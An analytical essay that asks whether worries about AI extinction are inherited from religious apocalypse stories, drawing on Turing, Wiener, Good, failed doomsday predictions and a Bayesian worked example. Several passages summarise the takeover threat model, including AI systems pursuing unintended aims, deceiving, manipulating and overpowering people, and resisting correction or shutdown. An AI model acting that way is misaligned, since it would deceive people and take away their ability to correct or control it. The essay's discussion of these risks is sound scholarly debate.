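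There is little evidence that worries about AI are inherited from religion. Geraci's parallels with religion are closest in Moravec and Kurzweil, who promise immortality, and much looser in warnings that nobody will survive. Inheritance also doesn't easily explain why experts change their minds. Current Affairs' *The Singularity Prophets*, a hostile article from 2020, cites Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, as an expert who thought superintelligence was of minimal concern. A few years later *Memetic Judo #1*, a forum post that answers objections to AI risk, listed him among the leading researchers who were worried. Bengio has said that ChatGPT changed his mind. He had been exposed to the same stories about the end of the world all along, so they cannot by themselves explain why he became worried when he did.

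It is much easier to accept that evidence about AI did not shape the apocalyptic story, since the Book of Revelation predicted the end long before computers existed.

But even if both premises were true, the conclusion would follow only for people who had no other reason to believe in the danger.

### When a belief's origin matters

The genetic fallacy is the mistake of treating a belief's origin as enough to show whether it is true. The chemist August Kekulé said he thought of benzene's ring structure while daydreaming about a snake seizing its own tail. The daydream is no reason to reject the structure, which chemists accept because it explains how benzene behaves.

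Learning where a belief came from can still be a good reason to give it up. Suppose a woman thinks it is four o'clock because she looked at the station clock, and then learns that the clock stopped yesterday. It may well be four o'clock, but she no longer has a reason to think so. If she had also checked her phone, she would still have one.

Some people's fear of AI probably is like the woman's belief before she checked her phone. A man who has seen all the *Terminator* films, but cannot say why a machine would attack anyone, should become less confident when he realizes that his fear came from them. But if someone can explain the danger without appealing to the films, a critic who wants to change that person's mind has to address the explanation.

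### Capability, goals and correction

Most AI risk arguments rely on three premises. The first is that AI systems will become more capable than people at things that bring power, such as planning, persuasion and research. The second is that their goals may differ from what people want. The third is that people may be unable to correct or switch off such a system once it starts to go wrong. If all three are true, humanity could permanently lose control of its future, and perhaps die out.

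*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a short version of the AI risk argument by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. He expects AI systems to develop unintended aims and to deceive, manipulate and overpower people in pursuing them. By "aims" he means states of the world that a system calculates and plans towards, as a chess program aims for checkmate, rather than feelings.

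Apocalyptic culture could easily affect *when* people expect machines to become more capable than humans, because it accustoms them to the idea that the last age will begin in their own lifetime. It has less influence over *whether* they expect it, since they can watch machines improve. For example, Norbert Wiener (1960), the mathematician who founded cybernetics, reported in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* that a checkers program that learned from its own games could beat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play.

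Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, finds that nearly all careful accounts attribute the danger from AI to indifference, not to the malevolence of robots in films. The Singularity Institute, as Yudkowsky's organization was then called, likewise dismissed the "robot rebellion" as science fiction. It argued that people need scarce resources to survive and that AI systems might use those resources for something else. If Revelation had shaped the premise about goals, we might expect these accounts to describe machines that hate us, as the dragon in Revelation hates the faithful.

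Discussions of machines' goals do include another kind of story, about wishes that come true too literally. These stories have nothing to do with the last days. Wiener retells "The Monkey's Paw", in which a father wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death in a factory. Current Affairs complains that Bostrom's best-known thought experiment, about an AI that destroys everything to make paperclips, mostly recycles the myth of King Midas.

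Wiener also made his point without supernatural tales like "The Monkey's Paw." He imagined a machine that learns to fight a nuclear war by playing war games. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may "win a nominal victory on points" while the country is destroyed. Engineers can check a scoring rule for this kind of flaw without holding any supernatural beliefs.

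Apocalyptic culture is most likely to have influenced the premise about correction. An apocalypse is sudden and final, and in some versions of the AI risk argument humanity gets only one chance. The student's essay objects that climate scientists expect familiar causes to keep working, whereas both evangelicals and people who predict an AI apocalypse expect history to break off abruptly. A reader who grew up hearing about the last days might accept such a break too readily and forget that smaller failures could come first. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, discusses this objection as the "Checkpoints for Intervention" argument, which holds that people would have many opportunities to step in before a system became unstoppable.

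However, Wiener's reason for worrying about correction does not require a sudden break. To stop a machine in time, people must first notice that something is wrong. He compared them to patients with ataxia, who have healthy muscles but fall over because their bodies do not tell them what position they are in. If a machine works faster than people can follow, "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". He gave the example of a bottle factory owner who goes bankrupt because he learns six months too late that the machines should have stopped making bottles. This disaster is slow and mundane, and it is hard to see any resemblance to the Book of Revelation.

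### Where judgement fills the gaps

A critic could reasonably accept that all three premises could be true but object to the probabilities people assign to them. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of the dangers of AI, says there is no standard method for estimating "P(doom)", the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. Each estimate depends on one person's views about, for example, how soon powerful AI will arrive and how hard it will be to control.

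Estimates of AI risk vary widely. According to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, Yudkowsky puts the probability above 95 percent and Geoffrey Hinton puts it at 50 percent. Amodei's estimate of 10 to 25 percent is not directly comparable, because he was talking about something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of civilization, including through the actions of people and states.

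Such gaps can arise from multiplying probabilities. If someone gives each of the three premises an 80 percent chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are true, the chance that all three are true is about 51 percent. Someone who gives each premise 50 percent gets 12.5 percent, and someone who gives each 30 percent gets 2.7 percent. The highest and lowest results differ nearly twentyfold, although none of the probabilities for individual premises is outlandish.

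Nobody has the data to settle whether 30 or 80 percent is right, so a vague feeling that history is heading for a climax could raise all three figures without the person noticing. This is the best case for taking the religious comparison seriously. It requires only that culture can affect a guess, not that anybody copied Revelation or expects a paradise.

Hughes argues in *Millennial Tendencies in Response to Apocalyptic Threats* (2008) that millennialist habits of thought can lead people to underestimate catastrophic risks as well as overestimate them, and can make them fatalistic. Someone who believes, as Kurzweil does, that the growth of intelligence is good may assign too low a probability to the premise about goals. A critic who does not know which bias is stronger in a particular forecaster should treat that person's estimate as less certain, but has no reason to assume that the correct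 probability is close to zero.

*The Apocalypse Gap*, from Daniel Dashnaw Couples Therapy, describes a survey of more than 1,400 American adults about how they imagine the end of the world and how those beliefs affect their responses to global risks. To test the debunking argument, researchers would also need to compare people who know the same facts about AI but have different beliefs about how the world will end. If their estimates of the danger differed, culture would be a likely reason.

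Possible bias matters most to people who take an expert's estimate on trust. Someone who believes the risk is 50 percent only because Hinton said so has good reason to ask what might have influenced him. The question matters less to someone who has studied the argument, because Hinton's upbringing has no effect on whether a machine's goals will match its makers'.

*Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks down opinions about AI risk into premises and conclusions, reconstructs the reasoning behind a broader accusation by the investor Marc Andreessen. He holds that claims nobody can test are religious speculation, not science, and that extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof. He also thinks it is contradictory to imagine a machine clever enough to destroy the world but limited enough to follow a rule blindly.

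A prediction that AI will kill everyone by 2030 would be falsified if anyone were alive in 2031, though nobody would be left to confirm it if it came true. Andreessen's objection is stronger against warnings that give no date, because continued survival can never refute them. But researchers can test parts of the argument separately, such as whether AI systems pursue goals their makers did not intend or resist attempts to change them. The alleged contradiction confuses skill with goals, since a chess program can beat the world champion without evaluating whether winning is worthwhile.

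### How Turing and Good reached the worry

Some of the first people to write about the danger gave technical reasons for it. In a 1951 lecture, Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, argued that once machines could think, they would soon overtake people because they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He said, in a passage quoted by Current Affairs, that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control". In *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early arguments, Muehlhauser (2012) dates Good's first description of an intelligence explosion to 1959, several years before the paper that made the idea famous.

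Good's interest in neural networks also influenced that paper. Barrat writes in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that IBM asked Good in 1960 to evaluate the Perceptron, an early network that learned to recognize simple patterns. Good thought that such networks were as likely as ordinary programming to produce an intelligent machine. Two years later, he gave the first talks on which he based the paper.

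Turing, Wiener and Good had read stories too. Turing mentioned Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), whose characters have destroyed their machines for fear that they would evolve and take over, and Wiener also cited Butler. Good remarked that it is "sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously", in a passage reproduced in flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*. But Butler was playing with Darwin's theory, and the takeover his characters fear would happen by natural selection, without a final battle or a last judgment.

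Good's most religious-sounding claim was hopeful. He opened his 1965 paper by saying that humanity's survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine soon. Barrat says later writers usually leave this sentence out. Good was an atheist from a Jewish family who had helped build machines to break Nazi codes, so he had seen computers help save a country. In 1998, aged 82, he wrote in an unpublished note that he now suspected "survival" should be "extinction". He thought international competition would keep people from stopping the machines, and called humanity "lemmings".

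Good therefore still expected an intelligence explosion but had changed his mind about how it would end. His reason, competition between countries, is an ordinary political one that others can examine, and a story about salvation cannot easily explain his loss of hope. Yet in the same note he predicted that man will construct "the deus ex machina in his own image", a phrase that borrows from both Greek theatre and Genesis. Good could evidently use religious language while giving a non-religious reason for his change of mind.

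A critic can reply that people's published reasons may not be the ones that moved them. Turing might have felt uneasy about machines first and found an argument later. Even so, the argument can be sound, just as benzene has a ring structure whatever Kekulé dreamed about. But these early arguments were speculative, because no machine in 1951 could do much learning. They are good evidence that people can come to this worry without drawing on the Book of Revelation, but they only modestly support the worry itself. They do not answer the objection about probabilities, since neither Turing's lecture nor Wiener's article gives a percentage.

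### More than 200 failed doomsdays

Critics also argue from the record of past predictions, which does not depend on anybody's psychology. Thelot points to a Wikipedia list of more than 200 dates that people have predicted for the end of the world or a similar event. No apocalypse came on any of the dates that have passed, so perhaps people should expect the next prediction to fail too.

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a rule that quantifies this reasoning. If something has failed to happen on *n* occasions and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it will happen next time is 1/(*n* + 2). After 200 failures, that is 1 in 202, or about half a percent. Anyone who accepts this as a starting point will need strong evidence before worrying much about AI.

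One reply, from *Memetic Judo #1*, is that humanity can go extinct only once, so anyone alive to count the predictions of extinction will find that they all failed. People in a safe world would have such a list of failures, and so would extremely lucky people in a dangerous one, which means they can't tell from the list alone which world they live in.

This reply is correct about extinction but does not apply to most of the prophets on such a list. Harold Camping expected the world to be destroyed five months after the Rapture, so if he had been right, millions of people would have remained on Earth in the meantime to notice. The flood Dorothy Martin predicted would have left survivors outside North America. When a predicted event would have left witnesses, its failure to occur is good evidence against the person who predicted it.

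A stronger reply is that the predictions on the list involve different mechanisms from predictions about AI. Thelot says that most of those on the list come from the Jewish, Christian and Muslim traditions. Their failure is a reason to distrust predictions based on scripture or visions, but it is weak evidence about predictions made in other ways. For centuries, men jumped from towers wearing home-made wings and crashed, which was good reason to distrust the next man who tried it but did not show that an aircraft with an engine would never fly.

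*Memetic Judo #1* includes a list by Will Petillo of doomsday warnings that had substantial support from experts. He says Malthus was wrong to predict that population would outgrow food. He counts the hole in the ozone layer, climate change and nuclear war as real dangers that people have so far averted, at least in part, by acting on the warnings. On this record, expert warnings look much better than religious ones.

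Petillo admits that he made the list from memory. A disaster that people averted can also be hard to tell from one that was never going to happen. Scientists can tell the difference for ozone, because chemists worked out how certain gases destroy it and satellites have tracked its slow recovery since countries stopped making those gases. Nobody knows how much of the credit for avoiding nuclear war belongs to luck. The ozone hole, though dangerous, was never likely to kill everyone. The list supports taking expert warnings seriously, but it is too short and too mixed to give a probability of extinction.

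*Memetic Judo #1* also describes an argument by Connor Leahy, who compares technologies by their "blast radius". Swords are deadlier than clubs, an accident at an explosives plant can flatten the surrounding streets, and a nuclear war could wipe out cities across the world. Extending this trend suggests that some technology will eventually endanger the whole Earth. Leahy and Thelot both extrapolate from the past, but they reach opposite conclusions because they chose different patterns to extend. Neither pattern includes anything specific about how AI works.

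The student's essay proposes a fairer test. People who predict a catastrophe should explain how their prediction differs from the failed ones and why the difference makes it more credible. Climate scientists pass this test because their past predictions have held up. According to the essay, one assessment covered 17 climate models published between 1970 and 2000, and all of them correctly projected warming, 10 by about the right amount. Nobody has a comparable record of predicting the goals of superhuman machines. The essay also counts AI researchers' broken promises against them, such as the disappointments described in a 1973 British government report. But those researchers overestimated the speed of progress, and recent forecasts have more often underestimated it. Their record is a reason to doubt predicted dates, but it doesn't settle what would happen if superhuman machines were built.

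### An example with invented numbers

Good was a Bayesian statistician, meaning he treated probabilities as degrees of belief and revised them as evidence came in. Barrat reports that late in life Good raised his probability that God exists from zero to 0.1. He did this to stay open to evidence, not because he had converted. A Bayesian who starts at zero can never revise that probability, whatever the evidence.

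The same method can show how much a resemblance to religion should count. Imagine 1,000 warnings of catastrophe, of which 100 are about real dangers and 900 are false alarms. Before learning anything more about a warning, we should give it a 10 percent chance of being true. Now suppose that 80 percent of the false alarms sound apocalyptic, compared with 40 percent of the true warnings. Suppose also that, among the warnings that sound apocalyptic, some piece of technical evidence turns up for half of the true ones and a tenth of the false ones.

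| | Real dangers | False alarms | Chance that the danger is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| All warnings | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| Those that sound apocalyptic | 40 | 720 | About 5% |
| Those that sound apocalyptic and have the technical evidence | 20 | 72 | About 22% |

In this example, a warning loses half its credibility because it sounds apocalyptic, but the technical evidence more than makes up for the loss. Even the halved figure would not support Thelot's conclusion about policy. An engineer who lowered the estimated chance of a dam's collapse from 10 percent to 5 would still want the dam inspected.

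The result depends on the assumption that false alarms sound apocalyptic more often than true warnings do. If 80 percent of the true warnings sounded apocalyptic too, the apocalyptic-sounding warnings would include 80 true ones and 720 false ones, and the chance that such a warning is true would stay at 10 percent.

This second assumption is closer to the truth for warnings of extinction, which sound apocalyptic because of their subject alone, whether they are true or false. An astronomer who discovered a large enough asteroid heading for Earth would have to announce the end of the world, and would sound like a prophet.

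Religious features count more against a warning when the danger does not require them. Someone who discovers an asteroid heading for Earth has no reason to promise that believers will survive, take the date from scripture or forbid questions. When a warning has features like these, something other than the danger has probably shaped it, which is a reason to trust it less. The differences from the Rapture that singularitarians list therefore matter to credibility where they are real. Warnings of extinction by AI mostly lack the promise and the scripture, so sounding religious should reduce their credibility only slightly.

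The example also assumes that the technical evidence is independent of the apocalyptic mood. If researchers who already expect doom design the tests and interpret the unclear results, the evidence may be weaker than it looks. If it were only twice as likely to turn up when the danger is real as when it is not, the chance would rise from 5 percent to about 10, back where it started. Critics who suspect a religious influence therefore have good reason to examine how researchers ran particular experiments.

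### Debunking the doubters

People who explain away the fear of AI can expect opponents to use the same argument against them. People may dismiss the danger because they cannot bear to think of humans as second best. That feeling does not depend on facts about AI either, so by the same reasoning their dismissal would be unjustified.

Financial interests, cultural outlook and religion could also explain why some people doubt AI risk. Andreessen invests in AI companies, so he has a financial reason to want the risk to be small. Hughes cites the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky's proposal that cultural orientations such as individualism and egalitarianism shape how people see the risks of technology. If so, some people may doubt the danger because they dislike the regulations that would follow from it. One reader of *Memetic Judo #1* often hears religious people argue that past doomsday predictions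 failed, and suspects that they assume nothing truly terrible can happen unless it is meant to.

Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, apply this approach to a whole literature. They classify sceptics' arguments by "the type of mistaken thinking involved" and say that doing so will implicitly reveal the sceptics' motives. To classify arguments this way is to assume that the sceptics are wrong before considering what they say. To their credit, they also reply to the arguments themselves, and they later write that they cannot in good faith say whether any sceptic has an ulterior motive. That position is better than their promise to reveal motives, though hard to reconcile with it.

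Wiener thought many people of his time "pooh-poohed" the dangers of machines because they assumed that nothing can come out of a machine that nobody has put into it. He answered them by describing a checkers program that beat its programmer, rather than by speculating about their pride.

*Computing machinery and intelligence* (Turing, 1950) describes a "heads in the sand" objection, which holds that thinking machines would be so dreadful that we had better hope they are impossible. Turing suspected that this view was especially common among intellectuals, since they value thinking most highly. He did not think it deserved a refutation, and suggested that people who felt this way needed consolation. But he answered his other opponents with arguments. Some of them claimed, based on a theorem of Kurt Gödel's, that there are questions no machine can answer correctly. Turing accepted the theorem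 and replied that nobody had proved that human minds are free of the same limits.
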